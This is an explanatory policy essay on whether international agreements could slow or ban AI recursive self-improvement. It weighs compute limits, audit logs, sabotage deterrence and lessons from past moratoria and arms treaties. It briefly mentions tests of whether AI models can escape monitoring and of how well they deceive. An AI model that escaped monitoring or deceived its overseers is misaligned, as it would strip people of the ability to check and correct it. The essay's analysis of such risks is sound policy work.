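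But loss doesn't capture what a model gains in the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which it learns from the results of its own attempts at tasks. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's index of ability. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives an example with a larger gap, in which OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly equal loss but scored 127 and 149. Kaplan expects a limit on loss to push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which has its own safety problems. Anthropic and OpenAI also measure loss on different texts, so they would need a common test before they could share a limit.

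Anthropic would instead combine tests of finished models, tests of whether they can escape monitoring, and a measure of how much AI contributes to building its successors. These are closer to what people worry about. But finished models can only be tested after they have been trained, and Scher and colleagues want developers to stop before they train anything dangerous. A limit on operations is crude, but inspectors can apply it before training starts.

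### Limiting total computing or automated research

An agreement could instead limit all of a developer's computing power, which would cover experiments, reinforcement learning and AI agents doing research. Developers spend so much on computing that it is hard to hide. In *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, an analysis for the research group Epoch AI, Josh You estimates that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023.

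A limit on total compute would also reduce what a company can offer its customers. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) therefore proposes limiting only the share used to make AI more capable. Each company would log every job its chips perform, sort the jobs into categories, and publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, for an outside auditor to check. In Dean and Larsen's example, the share for capabilities research falls from 66% to 20%. They argue that determined cheating could defeat this basic system, but that extra safeguards could reduce the error to about 6%.

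The categories are hard to define. *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) proposes treating unclear cases as capabilities research and ignoring anything that uses little computing power. That is sensible for an auditor, but it could miss a low-compute experiment that leads to an important new algorithm.

A limit on the share of computing used for research also does not limit the amount. If a company's computing power grew as fast as Anthropic's spending, fourfold a year, a cut from 66% to 20% would bring research computing back to its original level in about ten months. To slow research for longer, an agreement would have to limit the amount. A limit on total computing would cover work that companies spread over many small runs or moved into reinforcement learning, but it would not stop better algorithms from getting more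 out of each chip.

Limiting automated research would deal with one source of that progress. This would be hard to inspect, because an AI agent doing research runs on a finished model, just as a customer's chatbot does. MIRI's slow cables would stop the agent from training a large successor, but not from looking for better algorithms. Scher and colleagues thought in August 2025 that existing systems were not yet capable enough for this to matter much. METR's later estimate that AI accounts for most of the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that it now matters. By the drafters' reasoning, an agreement signed today would need more invasive checks on how people use existing models.

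Dean and Larsen's logs would help with this because they record what a company's own agents do and which jobs they start. The logs could work well for a company that has honest staff and faces penalties for lying. A secret government laboratory would keep no logs or false ones, so its rivals would again have to look for its chips.

### Deterrence by sabotage

The threat of sabotage might also restrain states without an agreement. *Superintelligence Strategy*, by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, calls this deterrence Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. If one state tried to use AI to dominate the others, its rivals would sabotage the project, first with covert cyberattacks and, if necessary, with strikes on its data centres.

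An uncertain threat of sabotage can still deter a developer. In the earlier prisoner's dilemma, a developer gets 10 for building alone and 6 if both hold back. If successful sabotage leaves the builder with nothing, a 40% chance of it lowers the expected payoff of building alone to 6, which removes the advantage over holding back.

But rivals can only sabotage projects they can detect. Satellite images can show a large data centre, but not whether it is being used to serve customers or to design the next model. METR had to work inside Anthropic to estimate how much the company's research had sped up, and a foreign intelligence service would need spies and hacking to learn as much. Recursive self-improvement may also have no clear starting point to look for.

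Poor visibility makes false alarms likely. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a rival makes a bid for dominance, and that an intelligence service detects 90% of real bids but raises the alarm in 10% of the years without a bid. About two-thirds of its alarms would then be false. A state that attacked after every alarm would mostly be attacking ordinary research, while one that waited for proof might act too late, especially if AI research sped up as much as Hendrycks and colleagues expect.

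Sabotage may also lead to wider conflict. A cyberattack might delay a project by weeks, but the project's owner can keep copies of the algorithms and models elsewhere, so the attacker would have to strike again or harder. An owner with nuclear weapons may escalate before it knows how far the attacks will go. Hendrycks and colleagues propose that states reduce this danger by making clear in advance how they would respond to each step, and by building data centres away from cities. Scher and colleagues leave the second measure out of their treaty, partly because they think attackers could disable a data centre without much harm to its surroundings.

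A state that expects to fall permanently behind might start a war while it still can. Patell and Guest note in *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) that researchers disagree widely about how likely this is, with Hendrycks and colleagues among those who think it most likely. The danger depends on what rivals believe, so it could arise even if superintelligence would never give anyone complete dominance.

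MAIM is also a response to one state pulling ahead. If American and Chinese companies automated their research at about the same pace, the two governments might see no reason to sabotage each other, and both countries could reach full RSI.

### Reassuring rivals

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could make such a war less likely by convincing its rivals that it would not use powerful AI to threaten their survival. They call this policy "restraint", although it does not involve giving up AI.

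Promises offer little reassurance, because a state with overwhelming power might care little about its reputation, and its leaders or their aims might change. Spending money to show good intentions does not help much either. Suppose avoiding a war is worth 20 to a peaceful state and 100 to an aggressive one, which hopes to dominate the others later. The peaceful state would not spend 30 on a gesture to avoid the war, but the aggressive one would.

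A more promising method is to penalise aggression itself or make it harder. A state could place assets in escrow and lose them if it broke its promise, though the assets would have to be worth more than it could gain by dominating everyone else. It could also try to build AI systems that refuse to help attack another country's sovereignty. Each system would then have to refuse to help build a successor without the same safeguard, and nobody yet knows how to guarantee this over many generations. Rivals would need to know that there were no secret systems without the safeguard, which might mean tracking large amounts of American computing power, as an AI treaty would require.

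Partial reassurance may be enough, because rivals are unlikely to be certain of the threat. Suppose a rival sees a 30% chance that AI can give anyone complete dominance, a 50% chance that the United States would then get it first, and a 40% chance that the United States would use that dominance to destroy other states. The overall risk is 6%. If reassurance lowered the 40% to 20%, the overall risk would fall to 3%, which might be too low to justify a war.

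This kind of restraint would not stop RSI, and it could remove one pressure to slow down by making other countries less afraid of American AI. It could also make a ban easier to agree on, because a state with less to fear from losing the race needs less trust in its rival to hold back.

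## What past moratoria and arms treaties achieved

No treaty on RSI exists, so evidence on whether one would last must come from other technologies. Scientists have paused research they thought dangerous, and states have given up whole classes of weapon. Some of these agreements ended within months, and others have lasted more than fifty years.

### Recombinant DNA

In the early 1970s biologists learned to join DNA from different species and copy it inside bacteria. They mostly used *E. coli*, which also lives in the human gut, so some worried that a laboratory strain carrying genes from a cancer virus might spread to people. *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1974) asked scientists throughout the world to postpone only two types of experiment. One would give bacteria new toxins or new resistance to antibiotics, and the other would join DNA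 from animal viruses to DNA that can copy itself. The postponement would last until scientists had assessed the hazards better or found ways to contain them, and an international meeting would discuss the matter early the next year. This was a far narrower request than the 2023 open letter that asked for a six-month pause in training powerful AI.

Nobody inspected laboratories during the recombinant DNA moratorium. Berg (2004) recalls in *Asilomar and recombinant DNA* that many scientists objected to the moratorium but everyone kept to it. It lasted seven months, until a conference at Asilomar, California, in February 1975, where most participants agreed to resume the work under strict guidelines.

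Those guidelines were easy to enforce because, according to the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980*, the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) paid for the vast majority of this research and could withhold funds from anyone who ignored the rules. The NIH's guidelines of July 1976 set stricter precautions for more dangerous experiments. The most dangerous work required airlocks and protective clothing, and some experiments required bacteria so weak that only about one in 100 million would survive outside the laboratory. European scientists helped to write guidelines on both sides of the Atlantic (Cassata and de Chadarevian, *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, 2025).

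The moratorium delayed the scientists' work by a few months. They all stopped together, so nobody lost a race to publish, and no company was selling products made with the technique. The later rules did not hold the industry back either. *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) finds that local regulations around Boston helped commercial biotechnology get started there. Private companies that took no NIH money followed the NIH guidelines voluntarily (Imperiale and Casadevall, 2025, *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*). The guidelines, much revised, were still in force fifty years later, when NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposed a replacement.

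The scientists also had a selfish reason to hold back. *Trust in Science*, a paper on gene editing, quotes Berg as saying that researchers feared a public debate would bring "crippling restrictions on molecular biology". By pausing first, they kept control of the rules. Berg doubts that the same approach would work for current controversies, partly because so many involve economic self-interest. The dangers turned out to be largely imaginary. Berg counts hundreds of millions of experiments over thirty years, with no documented harm to public health.

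### Influenza and the power of funding

Virologists started the next well-known pause. H5N1 bird flu had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it, but it did not spread from person to person. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, altered the virus so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*, recounts that Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues agreed in January 2012 to stop such work for 60 days. They extended the pause to a year.

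The researchers who had paused their work on modified H5N1 viruses also decided when to restart it. CIDRAP's *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from an infectious disease centre at the University of Minnesota, reports that they did not wait for new American rules because nobody knew how long those would take. Fouchier expected to resume the work that the NIH did not fund within weeks, while Kawaoka had to wait for the US government. The molecular biologist Richard Ebright called the decision "premature and irresponsible", since no independent body had compared the risks with the benefits.

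In October 2014, the US government responded to a series of accidents in its laboratories by stopping funding for research likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous or more transmissible in mammals. Earlier that year, one laboratory had found forgotten vials of smallpox virus, and another had contaminated a mild flu strain with H5N1. Agencies could exempt work urgently needed for public health or national security. The Department of Health and Human Services ended its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a system of special reviews.

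Unlike the virologists' promise, this pause had the NIH's money behind it. But Epstein found that under the reviews that replaced it, the department assessed only four projects in seven years. In a survey of biosafety professionals, 63 of the 361 who answered said that their institutions did research that might create enhanced pandemic pathogens. Either the respondents misunderstood the definition or most of this research escaped review, and Epstein finds neither explanation "very reassuring".

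The definition was hard to apply because reviewers had to judge in advance what sort of virus an experiment would produce. Some researchers objected that they would not need the experiment if they already knew. Regulators of AI training face the same difficulty. "Gain-of-function" also had two meanings, as RSI does, and Epstein traces a shouting match in the Senate in 2021 to this ambiguity. Senator Rand Paul used the term for any work that made a virus more harmful, and insisted that the NIH had funded such research in Wuhan. Anthony Fauci, a senior NIH official, used it only for work that required special review, and denied the claim.

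President Trump's May 2025 order, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025), suspended federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". A stricter review policy had been due to take effect the next day, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety*. In July 2026 a new policy (United States Government, 2026) turned the suspension into a funding ban with no end date. Researchers must declare in writing whether their work falls under it, and a review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations. At the maximum rate, a researcher who made one false declaration a year would have about a 68% chance of being audited at least once within four years. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years.

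Even this ban leaves out most work done purely on computers, as well as privately funded research, which can't be covered without a new law. Yet it also stops some research that seems fairly safe. Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) reports that 40 projects remain suspended, about half of them on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Cobb (2026), in *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research*, explains that the projects must wait until agencies finish their guidance. Microbiologists quoted in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration* fear that the ban will weaken the country's response to future outbreaks.

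### Edited children and mirror life

In 2015 leading biologists called on colleagues not to create children with edited genes, at least until the method was safe and society had broadly agreed to it. No inspectors enforced this norm, and laws differed between countries. Some of the biologists had led the recombinant DNA moratorium, and they presented the new debate as its continuation.

In November 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited to make them resistant to HIV. Chinese guidelines already forbade this. Several foreign scientists had known of his plans without raising the alarm. The public learned of the twins only because journalists uncovered the trial and He Jiankui wanted the credit. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison in 2019, and China later wrote a ban into its criminal law.

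His experiment broke the norm but did not lead many others to copy it. Most scientists condemned it, and couples who want to avoid passing on a genetic disease can usually have their embryos tested instead. Editing an embryo also doesn't put pressure on rival scientists to do the same. The first breach of a norm against RSI could, because it would threaten the position of everyone who had held back.

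Scientists called for restraint much earlier for mirror life. Natural proteins consist of "left-handed" amino acids, and DNA contains "right-handed" sugars. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. *From mRNA stabilisation to mirror life* describes early enthusiasm for such organisms, which might have supported an industrial biology immune to natural infections. In December 2024, a group of scientists, some of whom had been working towards mirror cells themselves, warned in *Science* that mirror bacteria might have no natural predators and that human immune systems might not work against them. *Mirror life at the crossroads* reports their argument that nobody should create mirror life unless new data dispelled these concerns. They thought mirror bacteria might be possible within 10 to 30 years.

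Nobody has made a mirror bacterium, although *The promise and peril of mirror bacteria* lists steps towards one, including mirror peptides and early work on mirror enzymes. Germany's biosafety commission endorsed the recommendations in September 2025, and the American policy of July 2026 bars federal funding for creating mirror organisms. Huxiu reports that no government had formally legislated against the research and that scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature.

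The condition for lifting this restraint may be impossible to meet. *Circularly polarized luminescence as a contingency assay for ‘mirror life’ bio-hazards* quotes the record of a British government meeting, which concluded that many of the risks would remain unknown unless mirror life "comes into being". So far the restraint has required little sacrifice, because no company or army is close to having anything it could use.

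### Secrecy and the Baruch Plan

Physicists faced a much more tempting technology in 1939. Leo Szilard realised that splitting uranium atoms might release enough neutrons to sustain a chain reaction and make a bomb possible. He asked colleagues in America, Britain and France not to publish their measurements, to keep them from Germany. Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in Paris refused and published that spring, and the attempt collapsed within about three months.

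American journals began withholding papers on fission in 1940, once the war had made the danger obvious. One result they held back was Enrico Fermi's finding that very pure graphite could help sustain a chain reaction. German physicists wrongly concluded that graphite would not work and relied on scarce heavy water instead. But withholding research can also reveal its importance. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flerov noticed that American papers on fission had stopped appearing and wrote to Stalin urging him to build a bomb.

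In June 1946, Bernard Baruch presented the United Nations with an American plan for international control of nuclear work. An international authority would own or manage every dangerous stage of that work, inspect all countries, and punish violators without any power having a veto. The United States would give up its bombs once the controls were working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed before discussing controls. It also objected to losing its veto, and it was already building its own bomb, which it tested in 1949.

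The United States and the Soviet Union were each asking the other to take the first risk. Even if both had preferred a world without nuclear weapons, which nobody can be sure of in Stalin's case, neither could have trusted the other to follow through. A plan made up of small steps that each side could check might have reduced this problem. But only the United States had atomic bombs, so the two sides could not take equal steps. The same difficulty would arise if a leader in AI agreed to stop while well ahead, because a freeze would preserve its advantage.

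### The treaties that limited nuclear weapons

In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s, but by 2025 only nine did. Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970, almost all other states have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. In return they get access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise from the five recognised nuclear powers to work towards disarmament. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material from declared sites.

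Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency at first had little power to look beyond the sites that members of the Non-Proliferation Treaty declared. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq, a member in good standing, had been running a large secret nuclear weapons programme. The agency responded with stronger inspection rights, which states may choose to accept. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, announced its withdrawal in 2003 and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. India, Pakistan and Israel, which also have nuclear weapons, never joined.

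The Non-Proliferation Treaty was one of several reasons states did not build nuclear weapons, and some would have held back without it. Many could do without a bomb because an ally would protect them or because their neighbours had agreed not to build one either. Building a bomb also requires large plants and rare materials, which are hard to hide.

Its members could also tolerate some failure, because North Korea's bomb made the world more dangerous but did not make restraint in Brazil or Sweden pointless.

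The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 had only two parties at first and much stricter checks. The United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and by 1991 they had destroyed 2,692 of them. Inspectors visited bases, watched crews destroy the missiles, and continuously monitored the gates of a missile factory in each country for 13 years. Both sides could still put similar missiles on ships and aircraft, so they could reach their targets without the land-based ones.

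Inspections under the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty ended in 2001, as the treaty had provided. In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile, which Russia denied. American officials also complained that the treaty did not bind China, which had built many missiles of the kind it banned. The United States left in August 2019, 31 years after the treaty took effect.

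### A ban without inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, prohibits states from developing, producing or stockpiling biological weapons. Imperiale and Casadevall count 188 members. The convention has no verification system, partly because weapons programmes are hard to identify. A laboratory developing an anthrax vaccine needs much of the same equipment as one producing anthrax as a weapon.

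The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, before the Biological Weapons Convention existed. It had nuclear weapons to deter attacks, and its generals doubted that germs would be much use on a battlefield. The Soviet Union signed the convention and then expanded its programme. Tens of thousands of people worked on it, many of them in Biopreparat, an organisation that claimed to do civilian research. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, and Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Western governments learned how large the programme was only after a senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989. President Yeltsin admitted its existence in 1992.

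Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, later said he had believed the Americans were also making biological weapons. He changed his mind after touring former American weapons sites in 1991 and finding no programme. Inspections in an assurance game are meant to prevent this error. Earlier visits might not have changed Soviet policy, since the leadership may have wanted the weapons regardless, but they would have removed one justification for making them.

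The ban on developing biological weapons failed badly in the Soviet Union, but Imperiale and Casadevall point out that no state is documented to have attacked another with a biological agent in the convention's first fifty years. This record is less reassuring about RSI, because a stored anthrax bomb harms the enemy only if somebody orders its use, whereas the most dangerous step in full RSI is running the process, which a developer would do inside its own data centre.

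### When a substitute is available

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 is the most successful of these agreements. It limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases that destroy the ozone layer and that manufacturers used in refrigerators and spray cans. Later amendments phased them out, and every member of the United Nations eventually joined. Countries have since eliminated about 99% of the ozone-destroying substances the protocol controls.

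Manufacturers could replace CFCs with other chemicals at a modest cost. DuPont, the largest producer, was developing substitutes and could expect a ban on CFCs to create a market for them. Richer countries set up a fund to help poorer ones switch, and parties to the Montreal Protocol restricted trade in CFCs with countries that hadn't joined, so countries gained little by staying out.

Atmospheric measurements also revealed cheating. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of the banned gas CFC-11 had been rising since about 2012, although countries were reporting almost no production. Measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan showed that much of the increase came from eastern China. Chinese authorities acted against illegal producers, and emissions fell again. The ozone layer could survive a few years of cheating, so other members had time to find the source and no reason to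 abandon the treaty.

### The cases compared

The judgements in the table are rough, especially those about private benefit. The last row gives the position of RSI in late 2026.

| Case | Private benefit forgone | How easily others could detect cheating | Capable actors | Substitutes | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recombinant DNA moratorium | Small: a delay to some experiments | Fairly easily, since scientists wanted to publish | A small research field | Other genetic experiments | 7 months, followed by rules |
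| H5N1 pause | Small: a delay to papers and grants | Fairly easily, for the same reason | A few teams | Other flu research | 1 year |
| US gain-of-function limits | Moderate: grants and some useful research | Easily for federal projects, poorly for private ones | Perhaps tens of institutions | Safer experiments, private money | 3 years from 2014; again since 2025 |
| Heritable genome editing | Moderate: fame and possible medical uses | Poorly before a birth | Many laboratories and clinics | Embryo testing, for most couples | Since 2015, with a breach in 2018 |
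| Mirror life | Small so far: distant industrial uses | Poorly with present methods | None yet | Mirror molecules without living cells | Since 2024 |
| Szilard's secrecy | Large: credit, and later a bomb | Easily, by reading journals | A few teams in several countries | None | About 3 months in 1939; resumed in 1940 |
| Baruch Plan | Very large: the bomb | Poorly without inspectors | One, soon two | None | Never began |
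| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Large for some states, small for many | Well at declared sites, less well elsewhere | Dozens of states | Protection by allies | Since 1970 |
| INF Treaty | Moderate: one class of missile | Very well until 2001 | Two rivals, plus outsiders | Missiles on ships and aircraft | 31 years |
| Biological Weapons Convention | Small for nuclear powers, larger for others | Poorly | Many states | Nuclear and conventional weapons | Since 1975, with major secret breaches |
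| Montreal Protocol | Small after substitutes appeared | Very well, through air samples | Many producers, a few of them large | Good and affordable | Since 1989 |
| RSI | Very large | Well for big data centres, poorly for algorithms | A few developers, probably more later | Slower research led by people | None yet |

Duration by itself is a poor measure of an agreement's success. The recombinant DNA moratorium was the shortest agreement that everyone kept, and it ended because it had served its purpose. The Biological Weapons Convention is over fifty years old, but the Soviet Union, one of its most powerful members, violated it from the start.

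This record gives little support to the strong form of premise 5, that restraint is bound to fail. The NPT and the Montreal Protocol have lasted for decades and still restrain most of their members. Their survival cannot refute the claim, though, because the claim sets no date by which restraint must fail. The milder form, that restraint is hard to maintain, fits the record better, although restraint has been fairly easy where members gave up little or could get most of what they wanted in some other way.

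### What RSI shares with the successes and the failures

RSI looks most like the early atomic bomb in what rivals would have to give up. Berg's biologists lost a few months of work, whereas AI developers would lose revenue, and a government might lose what it sees as a chance of military dominance. *Paths Untaken* (2022), an essay by the legal scholar Matthijs Maas for the legal site Verfassungsblog, lists features that seem to have helped people abandon other technologies. One is a long development period with an uncertain reward and no profitable products along the way. AI companies, by contrast, can earn revenue from partial success by selling each model they build.

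Maas adds that restraint was easier when a single institution controlled the technology or when the public disliked it, and he considers both conditions absent or weaker for AI. Nobody has the influence over AI research that the NIH had over recombinant DNA. The nearest equivalent is probably the small group of companies that make advanced chips and the machines to produce them. Governments could exert influence through these companies, as the United States already does with export controls, but the companies would lose sales, whereas the NIH lost nothing by refusing a grant.

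Slower research with people in charge could supply many of the civilian benefits of RSI, though later. A patient does not care whether a person or a machine discovered a medicine, just as a refrigerator's owner does not care which gas cools the food. But slower research cannot supply a lead over a rival who uses RSI. An agreement that covered every serious rival would remove much of the need for such a lead, so how well slower research can replace RSI depends on who joins.

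Large data centres would be easier to monitor than work on algorithms. A large data centre resembles a missile factory, which inspectors can watch from the gate, and the INF Treaty shows that two hostile powers can accept such inspections. Work on algorithms is more like germ research, because the same staff and equipment can do permitted and forbidden work. A treaty that counted chips but did not monitor algorithms would allow inspection of hardware, as the INF Treaty did, but it would share the main weakness of the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no inspection system.

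There are few leading developers at present, which favours an agreement. But the INF Treaty suggests that even if the United States and China kept their promises, a third country with good enough algorithms could make each of them want to leave the agreement.

The most important difference between past arms treaties and a ban on full RSI is that one violation could defeat the ban's purpose, unless other developers discovered it early enough to stop it. Suppose ten developers could carry out full RSI and each has a 95% chance of complying. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all ten comply is only about 60%. The same compliance rate would be a great success for the NPT, because one more nuclear state leaves most of the treaty's benefit intact. Past treaties with good records may therefore be poor precedents for a ban on RSI, though they are better precedents for an agreement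 to slow it down, where one violation does less damage if the others notice in time.

### Technologies that leave little trace

The table is a poor sample because it includes only famous cases, and a weapon that a committee rejected may be recorded only in an archive. Maas argues that people therefore underestimate how often restraint has happened. His examples of restraint include radiological "death dust", weather weapons, nuclear-powered aircraft, and Edward Teller's plans for a bomb some 670,000 times as powerful as the one dropped on Hiroshima. He also counts between 31 and 38 nuclear weapons programmes that states began or considered, most of which they abandoned. People at the time often thought such technologies were inevitable.

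But developers also drop technologies that work poorly or cost too much. Nuclear-powered aircraft needed heavy shielding and offered little that long-range missiles could not. Maas includes electric cars among his examples and says they lost ground early in the twentieth century because buyers thought petrol cars more masculine, but poor batteries could explain at least as much of the decline. He also lists a 250-year ban on firearms in Tokugawa Japan, though villagers there kept thousands of guns.

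One of his examples concerns AI itself. In the early 1990s DARPA, the American military's research agency, ended a ten-year programme to develop "machines that think" and moved the money to more practical computing. We can learn little about restraint from this decision not to pursue advanced AI, because the agency seems to have made it out of doubt that the programme would work rather than fear of the results.

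Maas also warns that when a state gives up a technology because of its risks, people may later wrongly assume that the technology was never practical and that the state would otherwise have raced for it. In a few of his cases, he finds real concern about risk, treaty commitments or public pressure.

These errors bias estimates of restraint in opposite directions. If developers built 50 dangerous technologies and dropped another 50, but historians knew of all 50 that were built and only 10 that were dropped, they would conclude that developers drop about 17% of dangerous technologies, when the true figure is 50%. If fear of harm explained only three of those ten dropped cases, and the ten were typical, restraint would account for 15 of the original 100 technologies. The historians' 17% would then be close to the true rate of restraint, but only because two large errors happened to cancel out.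 Nobody knows how large the errors are in the real record.

AI Impacts, the research group associated with Katja Grace, tries to distinguish technologies that people chose not to pursue from those that offered little value. For its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project*, the group looks for cases in which someone could have gained a great deal from a technology but held back for ethical reasons or because it would harm others. Its list, *Incentivized technologies not pursued*, includes three cases it has investigated.

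- *Nuclear power.* Some countries gave up benefits worth $1 billion to $10 billion and 1,000 to 10,000 lives a year after local opposition grew into national movements.
- *Geoengineering.* Opposition from scientists and environmental groups has prevented experiments on cooling the planet, which might be worth $1 trillion to $10 trillion a year by the middle of the century.
- *Vaccine challenge trials.* Researchers could have tested COVID-19 vaccines sooner by deliberately infecting volunteers. The group puts the cost of not doing so at $1 trillion to $10 trillion and 100,000 to 1 million lives.

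These figures show that governments sometimes forgo large benefits, but not that rivals will give up a decisive advantage over each other. Countries that closed nuclear plants could burn gas or import electricity instead, and governments may still pursue geoengineering, since most of its estimated benefit lies in the future.

The vaccine case suggests a different way restraint on RSI might come about. Ethics committees could block challenge trials, and society tends to blame such committees for harming volunteers but not for deaths caused by delay. A regulator with power over AI might have similar incentives, because the public would blame it for a disaster but would rarely notice if restraint delayed a medicine by five years. The developers' large incentives would then matter less, at least in countries where the regulator could resist their lobbying. The regulator could not restrain a rival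 government outside its jurisdiction.

Historians can also miss failures of restraint, because violators hide what they do. A ban may look successful for years while a member is breaking it, as the Soviet Union did with the Biological Weapons Convention.

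## Attempts by scientists and companies to pause AI development

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking every laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, for at least six months. The pause was to be public and verifiable, and the laboratories were to use it to write shared safety rules. If the laboratories could not arrange this quickly, the signatories wanted governments to impose a moratorium. Elon Musk signed, as did the AI researchers Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell.

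*Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) notes that tens of thousands of people signed the letter and no laboratory paused. In May 2023 Google announced that it was training Gemini, its answer to GPT-4. In July Anthropic released Claude 2, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said in April that the company was not training GPT-5 and would not be for some time, so OpenAI may have unintentionally kept to the letter's terms for a while.

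Felstead's explanation is that the laboratories were in an assurance game, in which none could be confident the others would follow. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), argues instead that a pause made little sense in 2023 because nobody could have used the time well. He says the models of the day could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very effectively, so studying their alignment would have been like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. If he thought so at the time, Anthropic would not have wanted a pause even with a guarantee that everyone else would join, so better verification would have made no difference.

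### A ban on superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute tried again with a much shorter statement. It called for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there was strong public support and broad scientific agreement that it could be done safely. More than 100,000 people eventually signed, including Bengio, the neural network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton, and public figures as different as Prince Harry and Donald Trump's former strategist Steve Bannon. The chief executives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind did not sign.

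This ban would last until safety was shown, so it would not expire after six months as the earlier pause would have. But it required no immediate change from laboratories. A company could keep training larger models and automating its research as long as it had not yet built a superintelligence. If recursive self-improvement is the route to superintelligence, a rule that applies only to the end product may take effect too late.

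Two months later OpenAI published its own warning about RSI. According to Axios, the company said RSI could be dangerous if researchers do not share information about it.

### A promise that Anthropic withdrew

A company can also restrain itself by publishing rules for its own conduct. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic used to commit itself to training a model only if it could promise beforehand that its safeguards would be sufficient. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic warns AI could soon build itself without human involvement* that Anthropic dropped this commitment in February 2026. Kaplan said that it "wouldn't actually help anyone" for the company to stop training while its competitors continued.

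The new policy commits Anthropic to being open about risks and to matching its rivals' safety efforts. The matching commitment gives the company a reason to improve if a rival becomes more careful, but it sets no minimum level of safety. Two companies that each promise to match the other can keep their promises even if both have poor safety.

Kaplan's reasoning is close to premise 5, though he was explaining a unilateral promise, which Anthropic could rewrite without anyone else's agreement.

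### Anthropic's conditional offer

Four months later, in *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic said it would expect to slow down or pause if other leading developers verifiably did the same. Favaro and Clark wrote that this would require several well-resourced laboratories, in more than one country, to stop under the same terms and be able to check on one another. Everyone would also have to agree in advance on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who settles disputes.

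They thought pausing alone would accomplish much less. One laboratory could pause immediately, but that would only change which company was in front, not start the wider deliberation they wanted. They also pointed out that the inspection systems behind agreements such as the INF Treaty took decades to build, adding "We don't have that long."

Some critics doubted Anthropic's motives. The company had confidentially filed for a share offering the week before, and investors had recently valued it at $965 billion, more than OpenAI. In SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic calls for global pause in AI development before humans lose control* (2026), the analyst Rob Enderle called the essay strategic marketing that presented Anthropic to investors as the leader in a technology needing "massive, ongoing funding". Holger Mueller, another analyst, asked whether the company wanted to freeze the market while it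 was ahead. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had already accused Anthropic of seeking regulation that would hold back its competitors, which the company denies.

Mueller's point is the strongest, because a freeze that kept Anthropic in front would not have appealed to the companies that had to accept it, much as the Baruch Plan did not appeal to the Soviet Union. However, a pause that suits Anthropic might still be good for everybody else. The offer's larger weakness was that Anthropic would have to give something up only if its rivals agreed and somebody built a verification system, and Nolan thought agreement unlikely with three of the main laboratories preparing to sell shares.

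Anthropic promised to bring together policymakers, researchers, civil society groups and other AI companies over the following months, and to publish the results. By December, those conversations had not led to an agreement to pause. Amodei set out the company's next detailed plans in essays that favoured slowing AI development over stopping it.

### Why competitors may not be allowed to agree

Even willing companies might break the law by agreeing to pause. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, America's main antitrust statute, forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under a "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harms. But they treat a few kinds, such as agreements to fix prices or limit output, as illegal *per se*, without considering any justification. A pause is in form a promise among competitors to stop developing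 and releasing products, so Felstead warns that a court might treat it as illegal *per se*.

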